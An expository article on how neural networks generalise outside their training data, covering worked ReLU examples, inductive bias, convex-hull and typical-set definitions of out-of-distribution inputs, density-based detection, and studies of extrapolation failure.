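# How neural networks generalise beyond their training data, and what "off-distribution" means

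## Learning a function from examples

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function reproduces a finite collection of examples, such as photographs paired with the names of what they show, or passages of text paired with the word that comes next. The trained function returns an output for any input in the right format, including inputs that resemble none of the examples. Researchers call such inputs off-distribution or, more often, out-of-distribution, though they disagree about where the boundary lies. The network's output for these inputs depends on the form of the function and the procedure that sets its weights, as well as on the examples.

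### A small network written out

A network computes a function f(x; w), where x is the input, a list of numbers, and w stands for all the weights. It does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a linear function of a linear function is linear. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. Its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a corner, and a network of these units is also piecewise linear. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, proved the converse, that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by some ReLU network.

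David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives a small example with three inputs, x, y and z, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true). The rule is "if x then y else z", so the output should equal y when x is 1 and z when x is 0. Two ReLU units are enough to compute this function.

```
h1 = max(0, x + y − 1)
h2 = max(0, −x + z)
output = σ(−5 + 10·h1 + 10·h2)
```

Here σ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For x = 1, y = 1, z = 0, the units give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and the output is σ(5) = 0.993, where the correct value is 1. For x = 1, y = 0, z = 1, both units give 0, and the output is σ(−5) = 0.007, where the correct value is 0. The output is this close to the correct value for all eight possible inputs.

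Poole and Mackworth picked those weights by hand. Training has to find weights without any insight into the rule. It starts from random ones and measures the misfit on the examples with a single number, the loss. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats:

```
w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)
```

∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, hence the name stochastic gradient descent, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch. After 10,000 epochs on the eight examples, one run arrived at the following network (without one negligible term):

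```
h1 = max(0, 2.47x − 2.74z + 2.74)
h2 = max(0, 3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)
output = σ(4.95 − 4.42·h1 + 6.64·h2)
```

The trained network also gets all eight inputs right to within 1%, but its arithmetic has little in common with that of the hand-made network. Training from other random starting weights could produce yet another solution. Both networks can also compute an output for x = 2, y = 0, z = 0, which is not an input in the task. The hand-made network outputs 0.993, while the trained one outputs 0.002.

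### Activations, and points in many dimensions

The pair (h1, h2) is the network's activation, or representation, of an input at the hidden layer. It is a point in a plane called the layer's activation space. The hand-made network maps its eight inputs to only three points in this plane: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output layer would also compute an output for any other point, including (−1, −1), which no input can produce because a ReLU never returns a negative number. So unfamiliar numbers can enter a network at the input, or an experimenter can place them directly in a layer.

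Realistic networks differ from this one mainly in size. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image is a list of 784 brightness values, or a point in a space with 784 dimensions, one for each value. *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes an MNIST network with 512 hidden units, so its activation space has 512 dimensions. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image.

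A language model looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The list has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*. Training on next-word prediction tends to put words that occur in similar contexts near one another, so "dog" ends up closer to "cat" than to "chair". The embeddings are stored in a table with one row for each vocabulary item, so a larger vocabulary requires more weights. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model of 31.7 billion parameters whose developers added 32,000 items to its vocabulary. This added 32,000 rows of 2,688 numbers to each of two tables, one at the model's input and one at its output, for a total of 172 million extra weights.

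The later layers of a language model transform each list of numbers using the surrounding text, and only some points in activation space arise this way. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes natural activations, which a model computes from real text, from synthetic ones, which experimenters construct. One of the paper's methods for constructing them is to take many natural activations and shuffle the values of each coordinate among them. The results have the same average and spread as real activations in each coordinate, but the shuffle determines which values occur together.

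### Error on the training distribution

Statistical learning theory treats the examples as independent random draws from a probability distribution over pairs of an input and its correct output. This is called the training distribution, and its support is the set of inputs it can produce. In the if-then-else task, the support has eight inputs, and the training data include all of them. For photographs, nobody can write down the distribution, and even a training set of millions contains only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

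Training error is the share of training examples on which the network is wrong. What usually matters more is the chance of an error on a fresh draw. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, write this for a classifier h and a distribution D as

```
L_D(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y],  with (X, Y) drawn from D
```

Nobody can compute this generalisation error exactly, because D is unknown. Practitioners estimate it by measuring the error on a test set of examples held back from training. The MNIST network above correctly labelled 98.4% of its training images and 97.0% of 10,000 test images, so it generalises well in the ordinary sense.

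That sense covers only new draws from the same distribution. L_D is an average that weights each input by its probability, so inputs outside the support don't affect it. We could change the MNIST network's outputs outside the support in any way without changing its training error, test error or generalisation error. We therefore can't infer anything about those outputs from a good test score without a further assumption. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, states that drawing conclusions about a second distribution requires an assumption about how it relates to the first.

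*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the same book, shows why with an extreme case. Suppose the pictures stay the same, but from tomorrow the correct label for every cat is "dog" and for every dog is "cat". Nothing in the pictures reveals the change, so no method of learning from yesterday's examples could allow for it. The chapter also describes a more ordinary failure, in which a company building self-driving cars added images from a game engine to the training data for its roadside detector. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned that texture. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model trained on a sine wave between −π and π, which cannot predict the wave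 correctly outside that range.

### Inductive bias

The straight line y = x passes through the five points (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and so does the curve y = (13x + 10x³ − 2x⁵)/21. Between −2 and 2 the two never differ by more than 0.35, but at x = 3 the line is at 3 and the curve is at −8.4. The points alone are no reason to prefer either. A learning method that returns one of them does so because of its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one function among those that fit the data equally well. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined inductive bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025) apart from consistency with the examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish a restriction, which limits the candidate functions, for example to straight lines, from a preference, which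 ranks them.

A preference that seems reasonable can still pick a strange function. Suppose the method adjusts the six coefficients of a degree-five polynomial by gradient descent, starting with all of them at zero. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that for linear problems like this one, gradient descent ends at the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. That sum is 1 for the line and 0.62 for the curve, which is the smallest for any polynomial of degree five or less that fits the points, so the method returns the curve.

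### Predictable, agreed on, correct

Three questions apply to a network's output on any input outside its training data. Can anyone predict the output from the data and the training method, without running the trained network? Do networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights produce the same output? Is the output correct?

The polynomial's output at x = 3 can be predictable and still be wrong. Anyone who knows how gradient descent updates the coefficients can work out before training that the output will be −8.4. If the five points came from the line y = x, the correct output is 3.

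Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong output. Suppose twenty networks learn to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which every dog stands on grass and every cat lies on a sofa. Given a cat on a lawn, all twenty output "dog". Before training, it might have been hard to predict whether they would rely on the grass or the shape of the ears, but they agree because the same easy cue was present in every training run. A twenty-first network would probably make the same mistake.

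Agreement is still useful evidence about average accuracy. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that the rate at which independently trained copies disagree on unlabelled test data accurately estimates their test error. In some cases, agreement on data from a different distribution also rises in proportion to agreement on the original one. But these patterns hold across whole collections of inputs, and particular inputs, like the cat on the lawn, can be exceptions.

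A network's output can be judged correct only if a right answer exists for that input. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation error as the average loss over a chosen distribution of inputs outside the support, measured against an underlying function that is also defined there. The if-then-else task has no right answer at x = 2, y = 0, z = 0 until someone supplies a convention. If every number other than zero counts as true, the rule returns y, which is 0, so the trained network is right and the hand-made one is wrong. Under the same convention, the input x = 0, y = 2, z = 0 should also give 0, but both networks output more than 0.99, so both are wrong.

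An output is arbitrary when independently trained networks disagree on it because neither the data nor a shared inductive bias determines the answer. For example, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained twenty image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. With the true labels, the networks made similar predictions on images outside the training set. They then trained twenty more networks after replacing every training label with a random draw from the ten classes. These networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and their predictions agreed on the training images. On unseen images, they became more confident as training went on, but their predictions also diverged more. The networks' predicted labels for a given test image were spread evenly over the ten classes.

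The networks would have agreed on unseen images, despite the random labels, if they had all copied the label of the nearest training image by the same measure of nearness. The unseen images came from the same collection as the training images, so an output can be arbitrary even when the input is not unusual. Unusual inputs also don't necessarily produce arbitrary outputs. Xu and colleagues note that training by gradient descent constrains what networks do outside the training distribution, even when the networks are flexible enough to approximate almost any function.

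## What counts as outside the training data

By the simplest definition, an input is off-distribution if it lies outside the support of the training distribution. This definition is of little use for photographs, because random noise in a camera's sensor gives almost any grid of pixel values some tiny probability, so hardly anything lies outside the support. Researchers therefore use measures they can compute from the training examples, and these often give conflicting results for the same input.

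### The convex hull

Picture the training examples as dots on a sheet of paper with a rubber band stretched around them. The band encloses their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. In any number of dimensions, a point z belongs to the hull of the examples x₁ to x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

```
z = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_N x_N,  with every yᵢ ≥ 0 and y₁ + … + y_N = 1
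```

Computing the faces of a hull is intractable in many dimensions, but testing whether a single point lies inside it is easy. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, write the test as a linear program. A standard solver either finds weights that make the point a weighted average of the examples or shows that none exist. They also note that the hull is useless when the data have more dimensions than examples, because it is then flat in some directions, like a triangle in a room, and a new point almost never lands in it.

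Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) went much further in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They defined interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it, and argued that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions, regardless of how the data are generated. For theoretical support, they cite a 1988 theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As they state it, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of N earlier points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, where d is the number of dimensions, and almost surely inside if N is above it. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³ points.

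That figure is far too low. The rate 2^(d/2) answers a related question, which is how many points one can draw before any of them lies inside the hull of the others. A theorem in Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, implies that a new point has an even chance of landing inside only after about (d/(2 ln 2))^(d/2) draws, or 10⁹³ for d = 100. The number also depends on the shape of the data. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) shows that for a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, the threshold is about e^(d/2), or 5 × 10²¹ for d = 100. The hull of randomly chosen corners of a cube fills most of the cube after about 1.21^d draws, which is only 240 million for d = 100. But for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, even this formula gives more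 than 10²⁵⁷ draws, so the conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues still holds.

The number of examples needed before new points are likely to fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, which is also the dimension of the hull. It can be large even when the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie, is small, as it may be for images with thousands of pixels. Points on a circle have intrinsic dimension 1, yet a new point on the circle always lies outside the hull of the others, because every straight line between two of them cuts across the inside. Balestriero and colleagues simulated a one-dimensional curve that winds through d dimensions and found that the number of examples needed grew exponentially with d. When they confined a Gaussian to a flat four-dimensional subspace,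 adding further dimensions around it did not change the number needed.

They then turned to the representations inside ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet18 turns each image into 512 numbers before choosing a label. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and, using only those numbers, counted how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

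| Test images inside the hull | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The figures for CIFAR were almost the same with random, untrained weights (88%, 23% and 0%). Since networks classify most of these test images correctly, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull does not stop a network from generalising well.

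### Inside the hull after all?

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had looked in the wrong space. He trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took the 128 activations of the last hidden layer. He then fitted an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress these activations into a narrow middle layer and reconstruct them from it. When he fed the reconstructions back into the classifier, it kept nearly all of its accuracy with a middle layer of eight numbers, and sometimes with only four. In the middle layer, almost every test image lay inside the hull of the training images when the layer had two to eight numbers, and about half did when it had 16.

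The measurements hardly conflict. Bonnasse-Gahot accepts that test images lie outside the hull in the 128 raw activations, and his shares at 8 and 16 dimensions are not far from those in the table at 10 and 20. The dispute is over how many dimensions to count. Balestriero and colleagues kept the coordinates as the network computes them, whereas an autoencoder can straighten a curved surface. Bonnasse-Gahot illustrates this with two units that respond most strongly to different positions along a line. A position halfway between two training positions is inside their hull, but the pair of responses traces an arc as the position moves, so the responses at the halfway position lie off the straight segment that forms the hull of the two training responses.

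The training task matters too. The ResNet18 had never learned to classify MNIST or CIFAR. Bonnasse-Gahot's networks had learned to sort those images into ten classes, so they could discard much of what distinguishes one frog from another. Among his networks, the more accurate ones needed fewer dimensions. Training on the same dataset can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet row of the table comes from a network trained on ImageNet. Perhaps 1,000 classes take up more dimensions than ten.

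Neither space is the correct one. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct the activations of ordinary images, so it may discard the unusual features of a strange image and place that image among the ordinary ones. His result is therefore good evidence about ordinary test images but weaker evidence about anything else.

Bonnasse-Gahot's second, more useful finding is that distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor of a correct label than hull membership. He compared the two in the 16-number code, where half the test images were inside the hull and half outside. A point in an empty part of the hull was more likely to be misclassified than one just outside it with close neighbours, a possibility that Barbiero and colleagues had already raised. Yousefzadeh (2023) reports that a measure built from the hull in a network's feature space and the boundaries between its classes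 can detect a considerable portion of the network's mistakes. This is some evidence that the hull still carries information, but because the measure also uses the class boundaries, its success doesn't establish how much the hull contributes.

### Density and the typical set

A probability density p(x) is high where examples are crowded and low where they are sparse, so a natural rule is to flag an input whose density falls below some threshold. If the data follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix S, which records how the coordinates vary together, the rule is equivalent to a limit on the Mahalanobis distance:

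```
d_M(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) )
```

This is the distance from the mean after rescaling each direction by the spread of the data. With one coordinate, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

The rule fails when the data has many dimensions. *The highest probability outcome can be out of distribution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a loaded die that lands on six 58% of the time. The most likely sequence of twelve rolls is twelve sixes, but it comes up only about once in 690 attempts. Exactly seven sixes, in any order, come up 23% of the time because so many sequences contain seven sixes. Twelve sixes would therefore look suspicious even from someone known to be using this die.

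Information theory has a name for the outcomes that do come up, the typical set. It contains the outcomes whose negative log density is close to its average, the entropy H:

```
| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε
```

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, where each coordinate is an independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this simplifies to

```
½ | d − ‖x‖² | ≤ ε
```

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. Take d = 1,000. The squared distance is a sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so it comes to about 1,000, and samples lie at a distance of √1000 ≈ 31.6, give or take 0.7. The density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, times the density at that distance. But the region around the centre has so little volume that a sample has less than one chance in 10²⁰ of falling within a distance of 25. In practice nobody will ever draw one. All the samples come from a thin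 shell.

Two samples are almost perpendicular, as random directions in many dimensions tend to be, so their midpoint's squared distance from the centre is about 500 and its distance about 22.4. The midpoint lies between two data points, yet the Gaussian essentially never produces a point so close to the centre. For a training set of 50,000 samples, the measures so far give the following results, with log densities relative to that of an average sample.

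| Point | Inside the hull | Log density | Distance to nearest training point | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new sample | No | 0 | about 41 | Yes |
| Midpoint of two training samples | Yes | +250 | 22.4 | No |
| Centre | Yes | +500 | about 29 | No |

Judged by the convex hull, density or distance, the midpoint is more ordinary than a new draw from the distribution. Only the typical set correctly excludes it. *The Typical Set of a High-Dimensional Gaussian Distribution*, a project page, explains that image generators that start from Gaussian noise are almost never trained on noise from the interior, and that moving the starting noise there can produce implausible images.

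The effect occurs only in high dimensions. In ten dimensions, the centre differs from the average by only 5 on the scale of ε, which is within the 6.6 needed to hold 99% of samples. The blog post *HMC fails when you initialize at the mode* (2024) notes that the 99% typical set includes the centre for d = 10 but excludes it for d = 100.

### When foreign images look likelier than familiar ones

Some generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, also compute a density for any input. A long-standing proposal was to protect a classifier by using such a model to reject low-density inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained a model called Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The usual score is in bits per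 pixel value, with lower scores meaning higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which corresponds to a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high for the house numbers.

Two other families of generative model behaved the same way. Glow trained on pictures of clothing also assigned a higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing. The effect didn't hold in reverse for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, since Glow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10.

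The Gaussian suggests an explanation, because its centre also has a high density and never turns up as a sample. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything resembling a house number. In a simplified version of the model, Nalisnick and colleagues could account for the gap by the means and variances of the two collections together with the curvature of the model's log density. The following year, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), they pointed out that the model trained on clothing gave its highest density to an all-black image, which it never generated either. They proposed to flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. For a batch of M images the test is

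```
| average of −log p over the batch − average of −log p over the training set | > ε
```

with ε set from images held back from training. It caught several of the cases that had defeated the simple threshold, but on the same pair of collections the result could vary drastically from one kind of generative model to another. The test also has an obvious blind spot, since foreign images pass if their average log density happens to match. Other researchers took different routes in the same period. Choi and colleagues considered typicality, judged that it was not the crucial factor, and combined the densities from several models instead. Ren and colleagues compared each density with that from a second model, trained on corrupted images to capture only the background. Typicality explains how a high density and a negligible chance of being sampled can go together. It doesn't establish that this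 is all that happened with the house numbers.

A density also depends on the coordinates used to record the data. Stretching a scale by some factor around a point divides the density there by the same factor. If we record men's heights as percentiles instead of centimetres, the density becomes the same everywhere, so a very short man at the first percentile is in no sparser a region than a man at the fiftieth. The typical set also depends on the coordinates, since every percentile is typical when heights are recorded this way.

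### Distance and classifiers

Measuring an input's distance to the training data does not require a model of the data's density. The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest training example. A common variant uses the k-th nearest, so that a single stray example does not make every input near it look familiar. Görgen, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning*, use such distances for networks that classify satellite scenes. They compute distances between representations and reject a new scene that lies beyond a threshold, because the accuracy measured earlier may not hold there. They report trade-offs between plain distance and Mahalanobis distance.

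Distance also depends on the space in which it is measured. Moving a handwritten digit a few pixels to the left leaves it the same digit to a reader, but its pixel values may then differ more from the original's than a different digit's would. In Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments, accuracy fell with distance in both the 128 activations and the compressed code, though some kinds of distance did not follow this pattern for his least successful networks on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian midpoint shows that a point can be a short distance away and still be atypical.

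The remaining measure is how well a classifier can tell new data from old. One mixes equal numbers of training examples and new inputs, trains a classifier to separate them, and checks its accuracy on examples held back. If the old data have density p and the new data density q, the best possible classifier gives an input x a probability of being new equal to

```
q(x) / ( p(x) + q(x) )
```

An accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no difference, and 100% means the two collections do not overlap. Changing the coordinates multiplies p and q by the same factor, so it does not change this probability. This is an advantage over density, which does depend on the coordinates.

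The measured accuracy still depends on the kind of classifier. A classifier that computes each point's distance from the centre can distinguish samples of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian from a separate collection of midpoints almost perfectly. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold, cannot exceed 54%, because along any single direction both collections are bell curves around zero that differ only in width. A classifier can also rely on differences that are irrelevant to the network under study. If the new photographs went through a different compression program, the classifier might reach 100% even though the network labelled them as accurately as before.

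Unlike the other measures, this one applies to whole collections of examples, and a collection can be unusual even when no single example in it is. In a coloured version of MNIST discussed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), colour predicts the label better than shape does during training, and at test time the relation between colour and label reverses. Any one test image could have appeared in training, but the proportions are new. The paper extends the idea of a hull to distributions. It counts a mixture of the training distributions as interpolation, and a distribution outside all such mixtures as extrapolation.

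### Gaps inside the data

An input can be outside the training data because it falls in a gap within the data, as well as because it lies beyond the edge. Lazebnik (2024), in *Introducing 'Inside' Out of Distribution*, imagines a researcher who measures men in Bolivia, where the average height is 163.0 cm, and in the Netherlands, where it is 183.8 cm. Most countries fall between the two. If the samples are of equal size, their joint mean is 173.4 cm, and a man of that height has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. By that measure he is as typical as possible, although the data are less than half as dense at 173.4 cm as they are near 163 cm.

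Lazebnik calls an input "inside" off-distribution in a feature if a detector flags its value as unfamiliar but the training data contain both smaller and larger values. If the training data have no values on one side, the input is "outside". This definition is easy to check but crude. If 999 training values lie between 0 and 1 and a single faulty one is far above 10, a flagged value of 10 counts as inside. Checking one feature at a time can also give a different result from checking the convex hull of the training data. If all the training points lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the point (0.1, 0.9) is within range on both features but outside the hull.

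To compare the two kinds, Lazebnik generated artificial datasets with up to 50 features, left gaps in them, and used an automated search to choose the best model for each. On average, error rose more for inputs beyond the range of the data than for inputs in the gaps. In the classification tasks, models did worse on inputs that were inside the range in some features and beyond it in others than on either kind alone. The target functions were random formulas, so the ranking is an average over them and need not hold for a particular problem. It would reverse if the function behaved unexpectedly in the gap.

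### New elements in familiar places

Materials science offers a large test of how far these definitions diverge in practice. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests in which they removed a whole category of materials from the training data, such as every compound containing magnesium, and had models predict properties of the missing ones. The main property was formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. In one large database, a neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out a single element, compared with 68% for a much simpler model based on decision trees.

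To explain this success, Li and colleagues distinguish two senses of off-distribution. A test set is statistically off-distribution if some attribute, such as which elements occur, is distributed differently than in the training set. It is representationally off-distribution if its materials lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's representation. They used UMAP to project the representations onto a plane, estimated the density of training materials there, and counted a test material as inside the region if the density around it exceeded a threshold. When they left magnesium out of training, 76% of the magnesium compounds still fell inside. When they left out oxygen, only 13% of the oxygen compounds did. Predictions for those compounds had an R² above 0.9, while the R² for the rest was close to zero. Earlier work had presented success on compounds of five or more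 elements, after training on simpler ones, as an emergent ability of large models. Li and colleagues found that 92% of these compounds, which are new combinations of familiar elements, fell inside.

More data helped only with materials inside the region the training data covered. For hydrogen compounds, most of which were outside that region, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million structures multiplied the error by five. All the models erred in the same direction, overestimating the formation energies of hydrogen and fluorine compounds.

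Li and colleagues acknowledge that density on the plane tracks the prediction error only loosely, and flattening a space to two dimensions can hide which points lie outside the training data. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the convex hull of the others. They projected the corners with eight methods, and in the resulting pictures many appeared to be surrounded by their neighbours. UMAP was not among the eight, but it too is built to preserve local neighbourhoods. The percentages are therefore rough, but the contrast between magnesium and oxygen is too large, and matches the errors too well, to be an artefact of the threshold alone.

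Whether a missing element counts as outside the training data can also depend on how a model's input represents it. ALIGNN and the tree-based models receive each element as a set of properties, such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so the values for an absent element are still close to those of chemically similar elements. A language model in the same study read descriptions of the crystals as text, where an absent element appears only as a new symbol. It did well on ordinary test data but worst of all the models in most of the tests with a missing element. Li and colleagues suggest that its input lacked the similarities between elements. Time series are similar, since a date after the end of a periodic record is new, but its phase in the cycle has occurred before. Whether an input is off-distribution therefore depends on the training set, how its contents are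 represented and the measure used.

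## Why the training data cannot settle what happens elsewhere

Suppose the training data cover inputs up to b, and a function f fits every example. We can add to f the term r·max(0, x − b), which is zero up to b and has slope r beyond it. Each value of r gives a different function, but all of them equal f wherever there are data, so they have the same training and test error. Requiring smooth functions doesn't help, because a smooth term can do the same. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, call extrapolation ill-posed for this reason, since the true function could behave in infinitely many ways outside the domain of the examples. A trained network computes only one of these functions, so something besides the examples must determine which one.

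### Telling two candidates apart

Real measurements contain noise, which makes it hard to distinguish even functions that differ slightly inside the training range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculated how hard. They suppose that one of two known processes produced the data. Each of the n examples is the value of the true process at a random input in the training window, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Over the window, the root-mean-square difference between the two processes is at most ε. Their Proposition 1 states that no procedure that sees only these examples can guarantee, whichever process is the true one, a probability of picking it above

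```
Φ( √n · ε / (2σ) )
```

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, so Φ(0) is 50%. The proof is geometric. Once the inputs are fixed, each process predicts n outputs, which form a point in n-dimensional space. Noise scatters the observed point around the true one equally in all directions. The best procedure picks the predicted point nearer to the observed one. The distance between the two predicted points is typically no more than √n·ε, and the procedure picks the wrong one when the noise in its direction exceeds half that distance.

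For n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the formula gives a limit of Φ(0.25), or about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The limit also applies to cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data to score each candidate, because it uses the same 100 examples. With 10,000 examples the limit would rise to 99.4%, so the proposition is informative only when data are scarce or noisy. But if two functions agree exactly inside the window and differ only outside it, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% for any number of examples.

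### A sine wave and a polynomial

Aguilar and colleagues' main illustration compares sin x with the first five terms of its Taylor series, a polynomial of degree nine:

```
x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880
```

Between −π and π, the root-mean-square difference between the sine and the polynomial is 0.0016. By the proposition, no test using 100 examples from this interval with noise of 0.2 can correctly identify which function generated them more than 52% of the time. Raising that limit to 98% would take about 250,000 examples. At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

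They then trained networks with five hidden layers on values of sin x for x between −π and π, this time without noise, and tested them between π and 3π. One version received x as input, and the other received sin x and cos x. The table also includes SINDy, a method that searches for a short formula, which here had to be built from powers of x. Errors are relative to the average size of the correct output, so a method that always outputs zero has an error of 100%.

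| Method, trained on the sine | Error inside the window | Error outside, if the sine is true | Error outside, if the polynomial is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network given (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Network given x | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| SINDy given x | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 42.5% |

The two networks fit the training window equally well. Outside it, the network that takes x as input follows neither curve and predicts less accurately than always outputting zero would.

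The pair (sin x, cos x) gives the position on a circle at angle x. The training window goes once around this circle, so every angle outside the window lands on a position that the training data already cover. For example, x = 7 has the same position as x = 0.717. The network therefore only has to interpolate, even when x is outside the window. This depends on knowing in advance that the function repeats every 2π. If the polynomial had been the true function, the same features would have produced an error of 99.8%, and the training error would have shown almost no sign of it.

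Pretrained models also favour some continuations over others that fit the data equally well. TimesFM, a forecasting model trained on many time series, continued the sine with an error of 8.9%. When the researchers gave it values of the polynomial instead, it still produced a wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. With the same weights, TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, had an error of 226.2% when given x and 0.1% when given the circle coordinates.

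Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition places no limit on this experiment, because exact values distinguish the sine from the polynomial. The data contained enough information to tell the two apart, but nothing in the training of the network given x led it to continue the wave. Ordinary model selection also sometimes failed. In 300 trials with linear regression, cross-validation chose the circle coordinates 244 times and a polynomial of degree seven or nine the other 56 times. Scoring the candidates on a narrow strip just beyond the training range picked the circle coordinates every time, because the candidates begin to differ there. But this requires data from beyond the training range, and functions that agree on the strip can still differ further out.

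### No free lunch

The best-known results of this kind are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published for learning algorithms in 1996. They concern a method's error averaged over every possible labelling of the inputs, with equal weight on each. For example, seven binary digits can form 128 different inputs. If a method sees the labels of 64, the rest can be labelled 0 or 1 in 2⁶⁴ ways, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Each unseen input is labelled 0 in exactly half of these, so every method is right about the unseen inputs half the time on average.

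In real problems, not every labelling is equally likely. If we assume that similar inputs tend to have similar labels, the no-free-lunch theorems no longer apply, and a method can predict new draws from the training distribution. But this assumption doesn't help us choose between the sine and the polynomial, because both are smooth. Aguilar and colleagues point out that the two problems have different remedies. Assuming regularity removes the no-free-lunch problem but leaves the ambiguity outside the window. Data from beyond the window can resolve that ambiguity, but they don't help when every labelling is equally likely.

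### When good features are not enough

By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period equals 1.5 times the logarithm of its distance from its star, minus half the logarithm of the star's mass, plus a constant. Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict this period on 1,881 known planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested them on 481 that orbit further out. A network given the raw distance and mass had an error of 6.9% on the near planets and 79.0% on the far ones. Linear regression on the logarithms had errors of 4.2% and 3.8%. A network given the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9% on the far planets.

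The circle coordinates bring distant inputs back among the training data, but logarithms only compress the scale. The far planets remain outside the range, so the model has to continue a straight line. Linear regression always does this, and the network did not. (A ReLU network does continue in straight lines far from its data, though not necessarily with the right slope.)

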